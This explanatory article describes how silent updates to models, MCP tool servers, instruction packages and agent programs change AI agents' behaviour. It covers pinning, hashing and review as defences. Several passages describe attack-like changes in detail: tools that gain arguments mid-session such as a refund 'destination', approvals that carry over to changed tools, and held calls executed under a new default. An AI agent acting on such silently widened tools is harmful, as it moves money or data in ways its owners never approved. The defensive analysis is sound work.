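# Silent behavior changes when the tools, models or instructions an agent depends on are updated

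## How an agent can change when its owner has changed nothing

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a task in several steps, using tools to do things like look up a record, send a message or edit a file. Most organizations that run agents build only part of the system themselves. They rent the model from a provider over the internet, connect it to tools that other companies run, and load instructions and software that outsiders maintain. When any of these suppliers updates its part, the agent may act differently, for better or worse, even though its owner (the team that runs it and is responsible for it) has changed nothing.

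### The parts of an agent and one step of its work

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, its tools, its language model and the logic that orders its steps. A deployed agent reaches its model through a *model endpoint*, the network address and model name through which a provider serves the model. A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to agents and carries out the calls they make. The agent's instructions include a *system prompt*, which comes before the user's request, and often *instruction packages*, which are reusable sets of written instructions usually sold or shared as "skills" or "plugins". The *agent program*, often called the harness, runs the model in a loop, supplies the instructions and handles tool calls.

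A hypothetical software company uses an agent to handle support tickets. The company rents the agent's model from a large provider. The agent reads and replies to tickets through a tool server run by the ticketing system's vendor, and it looks up charges and issues refunds through another run by a payment company. The company's staff wrote the system prompt, but an outside author maintains the instruction package on refund requests, and a software vendor supplies the agent program.

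A customer writes that the company charged her twice. Before the model can act, the agent program must find out which tools are available. The common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The program sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a name, an explanatory text and an input format for every tool (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Together these make up the *tool description*.

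The program then sends the tool descriptions, the instructions and the ticket to the model endpoint in one request. The model responds with a structured call containing the name of the charge-lookup tool and the customer's number. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the application, not the model, carries out the call and sends the result back in a new request, along with the whole conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. The model receives only a tool's description and results, never its code. If the payment company changes what its refund tool does but not the description, nothing in the model's input changes until a result comes back, and perhaps not even then.

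Some tools run outside the owner's program. Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before any reply reaches the owner's program.

The ticket agent's owner has a different degree of control over each part:

| Part | Who can change it | Does the owner get notice? | Can the owner refuse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | The model provider | Usually for a new model, less reliably for changes around it | In part, by asking for a fixed version while the provider still offers one |
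| Ticketing and payment tool servers | The companies that run them | Only if the server sends notices and the agent program subscribes | No, short of blocking the tool |
| System prompt | The owner's staff | Yes | Yes |
| Refund instruction package | Its outside author | Depends on how the owner installed it | Yes, by keeping a fixed copy |
| Agent program | Its vendor | Not necessarily; updates may install in the background | Usually, by switching off automatic updates |

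Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server can change its list of tools without notifying every program that uses it. The server "should" announce the change, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement, and the announcement goes only to programs that have subscribed to it. The protocol provides no notice when a tool's behavior changes but the list stays the same.

For the last two rows, the answer depends on installation choices that a busy team may never have considered. By default, for example, native installations of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, update themselves in the background, while copies from package managers such as Homebrew wait for a manual update. Users of the native version can choose a delayed release channel or turn automatic updates off. Plugin updates also vary by marketplace. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* reports that official marketplaces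 update automatically by default and third-party ones do not, and in the community marketplace Anthropic ties each plugin to one specific revision in the catalog.

Updated instructions can also change an agent's behavior considerably. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared coding agents given an old version of an instruction package with the same agents given the new version. In a sandbox where agents could execute commands, the new version raised the rate at which they took the required action by an average of 23 percentage points across four agents (interval 15 to 31). Part of that gain may come from the test setup. The sandbox held the code as it stood when the new version appeared, so the old instructions could point to files that no longer existed. But owners face the same mismatch when their instruction package and its surroundings drift apart, and the gain was similar, between 18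 and 33 points, when three open models worked with read-only tools. These changes were improvements, but an edit with that much effect could presumably also change the ticket agent's behavior in ways its owner does not want.

### What counts as a silent update

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines an update as silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider has not told the public. Under this main definition, public documentation, versioning information or a fresh evaluation is enough to stop an update from counting as silent. The paper's working rule for scoring providers is stricter and requires a disclosure that links the change to a named version and an effective date. A release note announcing better answers, with no version or date, would satisfy the main definition but fail the scoring rule. The scoring rule is the useful one for anyone trying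 to work out why an agent began to misbehave on a particular day.

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes into three layers. The *model layer* covers the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a provider may alter through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision). The *system layer* covers what the provider puts around the model: system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tool access, tokenizers, limits on computation, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. The *surface layer* covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its programming interface, and the substitution of one model for another in the middle of a session. They observe that governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

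Providers have ordinary reasons to make such changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention faster serving software, new hardware and responses to newly found ways around safety training. They also suspect that some providers quietly serve cheaper versions or switch to lighter models at peak hours. Changes can also result from accidents or sabotage. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt, which can change a model's answers even if its weights stay the same. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

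Public disclosure is too narrow a test for the owner of an agent, though it is sensible for a regulator or an outside auditor. The three layers describe only what a model provider does, but the ticket agent also depends on a payment company, a package author and a software vendor. A publicly announced update may also reach the agent before anyone on the owner's team has looked at it. DeepSeek's public release notes show ten releases over nineteen months behind the unchanged name `deepseek-chat`, an alias that the provider may point to a newer version. A company whose agent program used that name received each new model without deciding to switch.

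The wider definition is therefore the practical one: a silent update is a change to a dependency that reaches the agent without notice to its owner, or without the owner's review. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the organizational reason for including unreviewed changes. Companies with formal change control review the changes that their own people propose. No one inside the company proposes a provider's model release, so no one files a request or signs it off, and the company goes on treating its tests of the old model as evidence about the new one. The paper recommends suspending the agent at once, discarding the old baseline for its behavior and reinstating the agent only after a new validation, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk classes of agent. Few support desks would accept an outage at every model release, but the gap in review exists whether or not they adopt this remedy.

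The wider definition includes a great many harmless updates. Including them still seems right, because an owner who has not reviewed an update cannot know that it is harmless.

### Why ordinary software libraries are easier to hold still

Programmers who build on other people's code can reliably keep it from changing by using a lockfile, which lists the exact revision of every library. Later builds use those revisions until someone runs the update command. Rust's *Cargo.toml vs Cargo.lock* gives an example of what can happen without one. A project uses the newest version of a library, and the library changes overnight, so a programmer who builds the project today and a colleague who builds it tomorrow get different programs. JavaScript's package manager, npm, also uses a lockfile. Its *package-lock.json* page explains that the file contains a hash for each package, a short fingerprint computed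 from the package's contents, so that the installer can recognize a substituted file even if its version number is the same.

Fixing a dependency to one exact version in this way is called *pinning*. It works because the owner has a copy of that version. A model endpoint gives the owner only an address, so there is no copy to fingerprint. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that teams explicitly adopt a new library version after testing it, whereas a hosted model can change behind the same address with no new version to adopt.

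The owner can keep the ticket agent's refund package and program as files, and the old methods then apply to them with little change. The model and the two tool servers are services that run on other people's machines, so the owner has to rely on each supplier's promise to keep a version unchanged, and on tests that might show whether the supplier has done so.

### Why the same request can get different answers with no update

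Testing would be simple if an unchanged agent always gave the same answer. It does not, and the first cause is deliberate. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favors the leader:

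$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has only two possible continuations for the double-charge ticket, "refund" with a score of 2 and "escalate" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "refund" about 73% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 88% of the time, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. An agent makes many such random choices, and an early one can change which tool it calls and therefore everything it reads afterward. If each of ten steps independently had a 97% chance of going the usual way, about a quarter of runs would still have at least one step that went differently.

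Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers, because the scores a model gives to possible next tokens can vary slightly between runs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

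The differences between answers start with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines found that when a model generates text, the server produces exactly the same output if it is given exactly the same batch of requests. The differences therefore don't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers believe. When the researchers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines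 are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a run that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions.

Hardware adds to the variation, since a provider is likely to send successive requests to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in 2025 and plotted the log probabilities of the possible next tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities in the formula above). The values fluctuated around a steady average. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed for the random draws reduces variation within one version of the model but, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, doesn't prevent the provider from replacing the model.

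A single changed answer doesn't prove that anything was updated. An owner who saw "Queens" on Monday and "New York City" on Tuesday could have blamed an overnight update and been wrong. Chishti and colleagues faced the same difficulty when database code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for them passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface that showed no exact version, and they list normal randomness among the possible causes of apparent drift.

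In an illustrative scenario from Bhardwaj, an agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly until the provider updates the model, and then only 71%. Misrouting is now about four times as likely, but the owner can learn little from any single ticket, because the agent misrouted some before the update and still routes most correctly after it. The owner can detect the change only by running many tickets before and after the update and applying a statistical test to the difference.

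## Fixing the model version and knowing what that leaves open

An owner can compare the ticket agent before and after a model update only if the agent stays on the old model until the comparison is finished. With a rented model, the owner has to request a *snapshot*, a model identifier that the provider says always refers to one fixed version. An alias, like DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat`, comes with no such promise. OpenAI explained in 2023 that customers might want a snapshot because most of its measures improve with a new release but performance on some tasks may get worse. A user quotes this statement in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

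To keep the ticket agent's model from changing, the owner has to find out what the configured name refers to, replace it with a fixed version name if it is an alias, set every parameter that would otherwise take a default value, and log the identifier returned with each response.

### Aliases and snapshots

If the agent's configuration file contains the name `gpt-5.5`, the owner should replace it with `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists as the default snapshot.

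An owner who replaces an alias with a dated snapshot should use the one the alias refers to now, which may not be the newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that OpenAI released new snapshots of two small audio models on 15 December 2025 but moved the aliases `gpt-realtime-mini` and `gpt-audio-mini` to them only on 13 January. An owner who switched from the alias to the newest snapshot between those dates would have changed the model while trying to keep it fixed. Other aliases move more often. Between late May and early October 2026, OpenAI announced four new snapshots behind `chat-latest`, and each time it recommended other models for production use.

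OpenAI puts dates in its snapshot names, but an undated name from Anthropic can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* still described undated names as aliases, which the company usually moved within a week of a new release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that from the Claude 4.6 generation on, the undated name is itself the snapshot and any updated version gets a new name. So `claude-sonnet-4-6` is fixed, although it looks just like `claude-sonnet-4-5`, an alias that can move. The difference is easy to miss even for specialists such as Abraham and Bucknall, who describe the new rule correctly in one passage but give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in another.

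Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It recommends a specific stable name, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, for most production applications, but promises only that stable models "usually don't change". A "latest" name switches to the new model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. That email may well go to whoever opened the account, who may not be responsible for the agent. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day it released that model, according to the copy of its release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google Cloud also offers aliases that update automatically to the latest stable model.

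Documentation sometimes leaves it unclear whether a model name refers to a fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra`, under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases. The name may be fixed, like Anthropic's newer ones, or OpenAI may later point it to a different version. Unless OpenAI confirms that the name is fixed, an agent's owner should treat it as an alias.

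### Ten models behind one name

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates each of the ten releases behind `deepseek-chat` and describes most of them:

| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | Changes that DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Follows system prompts better; valid JSON (a structured data format) in 85% of internal tests, up from 78% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
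| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Chat and coding models merged into one |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics, coding and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, same interface |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | More accurate tool calls; new writing style |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode; better tool use |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
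| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | None listed in the entry |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | None listed in the entry |

The gaps between releases ranged from seven days to five months. The next release would have replaced V3.1-Terminus halfway through a two-week test.

Nearly all the reported changes are improvements, and a ticket agent probably gained from many of them. But according to the March 2025 entry, the new version fixed problems with tool calls in earlier versions of V3. An agent that used the alias had moved to V3 on 26 December, so it could have had those problems for almost three months even though its owner never chose the model. Pinning V3 would also have had a drawback, because the agent would have kept the faulty tool calls until someone decided to change versions. DeepSeek's entries list no dated name that an owner could have used to pin V3 at DeepSeek's own endpoint.

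In April 2026 DeepSeek switched `deepseek-chat` to a different model again, this time V4-Flash, and announced that the name would end on 24 July. The replacement name, `deepseek-v4-flash`, includes a version number, but customers who used it still got three different models in under five months. DeepSeek introduced the name in April, put a retrained model behind it on 31 July, and on 10 September retired that model and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash.

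### Explicit parameters and logged identifiers

If the owner leaves a setting out, the provider chooses its value, which may differ from one model to the next. *Reasoning effort*, for example, controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI set the default to medium for GPT-5, to none for GPT-5.1 and back to medium for GPT-5.5. If the ticket agent's owner had never set it, the agent would have stopped reasoning about disputed refunds after the upgrade to GPT-5.1 and started again after the upgrade to GPT-5.5. For customers moving to its newest family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises preserving their current *effective* effort where they can. An owner who has relied on the default would need to look up its old value and set it explicitly.

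Defaults can also change for models already in service. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI changed its default for prompt caching from short-term storage in memory to 24-hour retention for accounts without a zero-retention arrangement. This shouldn't alter the ticket agent's answers, but it affects how long OpenAI holds customers' details. An owner who had set the retention period explicitly would not have depended on the default.

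Some newer models no longer let an agent's owner fix the temperature. GPT-6 Astra takes no custom temperature, and other GPT-6 models take one only with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Model Catalog* lists the sampling parameters, including temperature, as removed in Claude Opus 4.7. Where a model still accepts a temperature, the owner should set it. Elsewhere the provider controls how random the answers are, and tests have to allow for that randomness.

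The output limit caps the number of tokens in a reply. If it is too low, a tool call or a reply to a customer may be cut off. The maximum also varies by model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and 128,000 for the current models. Anthropic lets programs query each model's limits and supported settings, so an owner can check the configuration before switching models instead of discovering problems through rejected requests.

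An explicit setting can still fail. In January 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in which two image models edited pictures at high fidelity even when customers had asked for low fidelity. Each important setting is worth testing at least once to confirm that it has its intended effect.

After fixing the settings, the owner also needs a record of which model handled each ticket. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend pinning the model identifier and logging it with every decision. They write about agents that propose how to recover from faults in industrial plants, but the advice applies equally to refund decisions. The ticket agent's program should store the returned identifier with each ticket, along with the settings and the time, and raise an alert if the identifier differs from the configured one.

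Such a log can reveal a moved alias or a substituted model if the provider reports it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the identifier in a response is only the provider's own statement. They found no public way, at any of nine providers, to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the identifier match the version the provider evaluated.

### What a fixed identifier leaves open

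Anthropic promises to keep the weights and configuration behind a model identifier unchanged, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each token, can still change. If a previously stable model starts to act differently, Anthropic considers the most likely cause to be an update to this surrounding infrastructure. Faults in the systems that serve Claude also made some of its answers worse in 2025.

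OpenAI made several changes of this kind in 2026 without changing a model's name. In February it altered its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on the same weights. In March it fixed a small bug in the image encoder, the component that converts pictures into input for the model, and told GPT-5.4 users that they didn't need to do anything. A more serious bug affected image encoding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September. OpenAI fixed it on 25 September and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. If the ticket agent reads screenshots of invoices, tests run on release day were out of date after that fix.

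Content filters sit outside the model too. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. The program then receives a normal response, marked as a refusal, instead of an error. An agent program that checks only for errors might close the ticket as if the customer had received an answer. A stricter classifier could therefore leave more tickets unanswered even if the model didn't change.

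One remedy is to have the provider retry a refused request on another model, but then the owner may again not know which model will answer. Anthropic offers a "default" mode, in which it recommends the substitute, and a mode in which the customer names one. The default works much like an alias, so an owner who wants fixed behavior should name the substitute. According to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing, a response contains a marker where the models switch, but later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the substitute with no marker. Searching the logs only for markers will miss those turns.

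Which model answers can also depend on how the request is sent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when classifiers flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own applications had Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead. The same prompt sent through the API got a refusal unless the customer had enabled a fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators who read only the answers could attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

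Differences between hosts, the companies that serve models to customers, add to the uncertainty. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own endpoint lacks. A ticket in which an angry customer makes a threat might therefore get through at OpenAI but not on Azure. Fallbacks also differ. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the software can use Anthropic's automatic retry only at Anthropic's own endpoint. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, it ignores the setting and issues a warning.

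Hosts may also store the same weights at different numerical precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds the weights, which can change which token the model rates most likely. Hosts quantize to save memory. At 16 bits each, 120 billion weights take up about 240 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 60. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI disclosed a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq disclosed no precision. Groq may use the same format, but its customers cannot tell from the documentation. Groq also automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer variants.

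The owner should therefore treat the host, the identifier and the settings together as the model version, and test a move to another host as carefully as a move to another model. Customers who use a gateway also need to fix the host there, if the gateway allows it. One gateway, OpenRouter, connects to more than 60 providers, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Changes within a single host are harder to control, and the owner usually has to learn of them from notices or by testing the live endpoint.

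### Content hashes and self-hosting

Replicate, another host, fixes more than a snapshot does. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash, much as npm does for software packages, and keeps older versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall argue that someone who records the hash during a test can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. They found no equivalent at the other fifteen providers and hosts in their sample.

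This is a stronger guarantee than a dated name, which a provider could in principle attach to different weights. It still depends on Replicate running the files that the hash identifies, because a customer who calls the model over the internet sees only its answers. Unlike Together AI, Replicate does not disclose numerical precision, so an owner may know that a version is unchanged without knowing at what precision it runs.

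The owner also takes on more maintenance. With an ordinary snapshot, the provider can repair an image encoder or speed up the serving software without the owner doing anything, though improvements to the model itself require a move to a new snapshot. With a content hash, a repair to anything inside the deployed version produces a new hash, so the owner has to notice the new version, test it and switch to it.

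An owner who wants full control can download a model whose developer publishes its weights (an open-weight model) and run it on the company's own machines. Vyas and colleagues note that such a model changes only when its operator updates it. The owner can fingerprint and keep the downloaded copy, as with a software library. The copy should include the weights, the tokenizer files and the template that arranges messages into model input.

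Chauvin and colleagues include changes to the serving environment among those that can shift a model's outputs. So besides keeping the copy, the owner has to fix the numerical precision, the serving software and its low-level computing routines, the version of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips) and the set of processors. Even then, answers can vary with batch size unless the owner uses slower routines like those Thinking Machines tested.

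Vyas and colleagues list other advantages of running a model locally: it avoids network delay, keeps company information from third parties and doesn't depend on an outside service agreement. The disadvantage they give is weaker reasoning for the same cost. The company must also pay for processors and people who can run them, which is a heavy commitment for a support desk with a few hundred tickets a day.

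An owner who self-hosts a model has to make all the repairs that a provider would otherwise make. These include patching security holes in the serving software, fixing faults like the image-encoding bugs, and retraining or replacing the model when someone finds a new way around its safety training. The owner also has to provide content filters, whereas DeepSeek, for instance, offers to screen inputs and outputs on its hosted service and tells customers who serve the public to turn this on.

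For the ticket agent, a snapshot with explicit settings is probably the better choice, because the provider maintains the serving software and the owner can test for the changes this causes. A company that may have to reproduce an agent's decision years later has a stronger reason to keep its own copy of the model, because no provider can retire it.

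## Checking tool servers for changed descriptions and changed effects

Pinning the model doesn't stop the ticket agent's tools from changing. The owner can catch a changed description by comparing it with an approved copy. It is harder to catch a change in what a tool does when its description stays the same, and if another company runs the server, the owner has no setting that prevents such a change.

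### How a new description reaches the model

Each entry that a server returns to a `tools/list` request has a tool's name, description and input format. It can also contain a title, an output format and *annotations*, which are hints about the tool's behavior, such as that it only reads data or that it can destroy data. Model Context Protocol requires programs to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. The list may depend on the credentials in the request, so a support agent and an administrator may see different tools on the same server.

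Since the revision of 28 July 2026, a program learns of updates by opening a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that names the kinds of notice it wants. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server first replies with the kinds it agrees to send. A program that never reads this reply could wait indefinitely for notices that the server doesn't support. Notices sent while the stream is down are lost. According to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* page, the official Python development kit does not replay them, so a program has to fetch the tool list again after reconnecting.

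The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) now also requires lists to include a field called `ttlMs`, which gives how many milliseconds a program may treat its copy as current. The specification's example uses 300,000, or five minutes. A program that fetches the list again whenever this period ends will pick up a new description within minutes, even if no notice arrives. The model will then read that description even if nobody on the owner's team has.

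Descriptions change often enough to matter. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked tools through successive versions of their servers and found that 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been dropped. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their listed description, packages or addresses, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so an owner can't use it to look up a tool's earlier description.

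### Whether agent programs ask for approval again

The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require or recommend that agent programs ask for approval again when an approved tool changes.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, checked what eight products do in that situation. They built a server whose file-reading tool changes in the middle of a session. It loses a restriction on which files it may open and gains an argument for a web address, while its name and explanatory text stay the same. They ran four of the products against this server, read the code of one and relied on documentation for three. The results are for versions current on 30 September 2026:

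| Product | What happens when an approved tool accepts more than before | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP development kits for TypeScript and Python | The program sends the wider call with no comparison | Test and code |
| Vercel AI SDK | The same by default; an optional check reports any change | Test and code |
| VS Code | The old approval still applies, because it depends on the tool's name | Code |
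| Claude Code | The program refreshes the list; its permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop, Cursor | Unknown | Documentation doesn't cover it |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | No warning, because it compared only the explanatory text | Test and code |

None of the six products whose behavior could be determined prompted for approval again. The scanner's developers have since removed even its comparison of tool descriptions.

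Many agent programs don't ask for approval by default, so there is no earlier approval to renew. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the default behavior of 41 open-source agent programs and development kits before an ordinary MCP call. Seven ask the user, and 32 have no approval step, including all 16 development kits in the sample. The study also estimates that 90% of the destructive tools on servers in the official registry have no confirmation step of their own. If the vendor built the ticket agent's program on one of these kits, refunds go through without a human decision unless someone has turned approval on.

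ChatGPT, by contrast, keeps a frozen copy of an approved app's tools until an administrator refreshes and republishes it, according to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in the OpenAI forum thread *MCP App updates / notification*. Published plugins follow a similar rule. When jbrodriguez asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small edit to one description had not appeared, the answer was that the edit needed a new draft, a new scan and another review.

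Freezing a copy of the tool descriptions lets reviewers control what the model reads, but the code on the server can still change. Nobody tells administrators that an app needs a review, and users may run into errors if the server changes incompatibly before the review. For a workspace's own servers, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains how an administrator can refresh the tool list without rebuilding the app.

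An agent program may also keep an old description by accident. A user of Cursor's command-line program complained in *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* that the program ignored change notices until the session restarted. Ignoring the notices delays an update without giving anyone a chance to review it.

### Comparing each description with an approved copy

Since the agent program may not ask again, the owner needs a separate check. It takes five steps:

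1. Fetch the complete tool list with the agent's own credentials. Long lists arrive in several pages, and another account may see different tools.
2. For each tool, write out the name, title, explanatory text, input format, output format and annotations in a standard form, with keys in alphabetical order and no spare spaces. Otherwise a server that merely reorders its keys will set off an alarm.
3. Compute a hash of the result, for example with the common SHA-256 function. Store it with the text itself, the server's address, the date and the reviewer's name.
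4. Whenever the agent program receives a tool list, compute the hashes again and compare them before the model sees anything.
5. If a hash matches, let the model use the tool. If it differs, or the tool is new, hold the tool back and send the old and new texts to a reviewer. Report missing tools too.

Older advice was to compare tool descriptions at every connection. The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the session, so the owner should now compare them at every fetch.

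Suppose the payment company's server offers a tool called `issue_refund`. The owner approved it in March, and in June the server returns a slightly different entry:

| Part of the entry | Approved in March | Received in June |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory text | "Refunds a charge. Without an amount, refunds the whole charge." | The same |
| `charge_id` | Text, required | The same |
| `amount` | Number, optional | The same |
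| `destination` | Absent | Text, optional: the account that receives the money |

The hashes differ, so the agent program withholds the tool, and refund tickets go to human staff until someone has reviewed the change. In March the agent could only refund the card that had paid. Now a customer can ask in a ticket for the refund to go to another account, and the model can comply. A compatibility check would miss this because every call that worked in March still works. The reviewer might approve the new version on condition that the agent program rejects any call containing `destination`.

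Ameur and colleagues call arguments of this kind *authority-bearing*, because their values control what a call acts on, where data goes, whose account is used or how a command runs. They give a real example from Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the model choose the program that interprets the command, so a rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what could run.

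A hash has to cover the whole entry. The scanner in the table above missed the change because it hashed only the explanatory text. Hashing only the input format would miss a new instruction in that text to refund first and investigate later. Microsoft (2026) recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the system prompt, which makes sense because the model reads both as instructions.

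The main drawback is the time it takes reviewers. Ameur and colleagues replayed 604 releases of 39 public servers from January 2025 to September 2026. Checking a hash of the whole definition would have required renewed approval 2,004 times, 807 of them for changes to descriptions or titles alone. For the official reference servers, the check produced about one approval request for every three steps from one sampled release to the next. For popular third-party servers, it produced about eight per step, not counting new tools. A reviewer who gets eight requests at each release may soon approve them without reading.

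Their own method requires review only when the new input format accepts something the old one didn't, which reduced the total to 645. Of the 580 changes that kept every old call valid, at least 76 added or widened an authority-bearing argument. But the method ignores descriptions, so it cannot replace the full hash for an agent whose model acts on them. It would work well for sorting the differences. The reviewer could look first at new or wider arguments and changed explanatory text, and leave for later any changes that only narrow what a tool accepts.

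The check can run in the agent program if its development kit lets the owner's code intercept a call before it runs, as 12 of the 16 kits that Yao and colleagues examined do. Otherwise it can run in a proxy, a small program between the agent program and the server. The prototype proxy in *SchemaCaps* hides withheld tools from the model and blocks calls to them. It adds about half a millisecond per call.

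### Changed effects behind the same description

A matching hash shows that a tool's description is the same, but the code behind it may have changed. When Ameur and colleagues deliberately changed a tool's behavior but kept its input format identical, none of the rules they compared caught the change, not even the strictest.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found real cases by running official releases of several tool servers against each other, with local recorders in place of live services. Two of the cases involve descriptions that stayed the same in every relevant respect:

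- The reference server for Git, the version-control program, has a tool that compares versions of a file. Release 2025.11.25 treated a certain argument as an option for Git itself and wrote a file to disk. Release 2025.12.18 rejected the same argument in all three paired runs.
- DBHub connects agents to databases and has a read-only mode. Release 0.22.2 changed the database even in that mode. Release 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five runs.

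Comparing hashes or fetching the list again would have revealed nothing in either case.

In a third case the description did change, but an agent could still get the wrong effect. GitHub's server has a tool that creates a code repository, with an optional argument to make it private. In June 2026, GitHub changed the default, so a call that gives only a name creates a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. A model that reads version 1.4's description can correctly omit the argument to create a private repository, but if the call reaches a server running version 1.3, the repository will be public. Microsoft's Azure server had a similar change between two test releases. The older release created a database service that was open to the public network, and the newer one closed it by default.

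A call can reach the wrong version of a server in several ordinary ways. A company may run several copies of a server and update them one at a time. Kim and Kang put two copies of each GitHub server version behind a load balancer, which distributes requests without reading them. Every call that the model formed from the new description requested a public repository if it reached an old copy. A rollback has the same result. In another test, the operators returned all the servers to version 1.3 while the agent's catalog still held the description from 1.4. The address hadn't changed, and every waiting call requested a public repository.

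### Calls that wait while the server changes

An agent is most exposed to a server update when a call has to wait. Suppose the ticket agent needs a manager's approval for refunds above $200. The model writes the call at 11:50, the payment company updates its server at noon, and the manager approves at 12:30. The model's call and the manager's approval were both based on the old description, but the updated server carries out the call.

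Kim and Kang tested this sequence with a hosted OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, and the permission system of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They invented a tool with an optional recipient. Under its first description, a call without a recipient went to a harmless destination. The model left the recipient out. While the call waited for permission, the researchers changed the default to a protected destination and sent the usual notice that the tool list had changed. Codex kept the call as written. All 12 held calls, across four update patterns, had the new effect.

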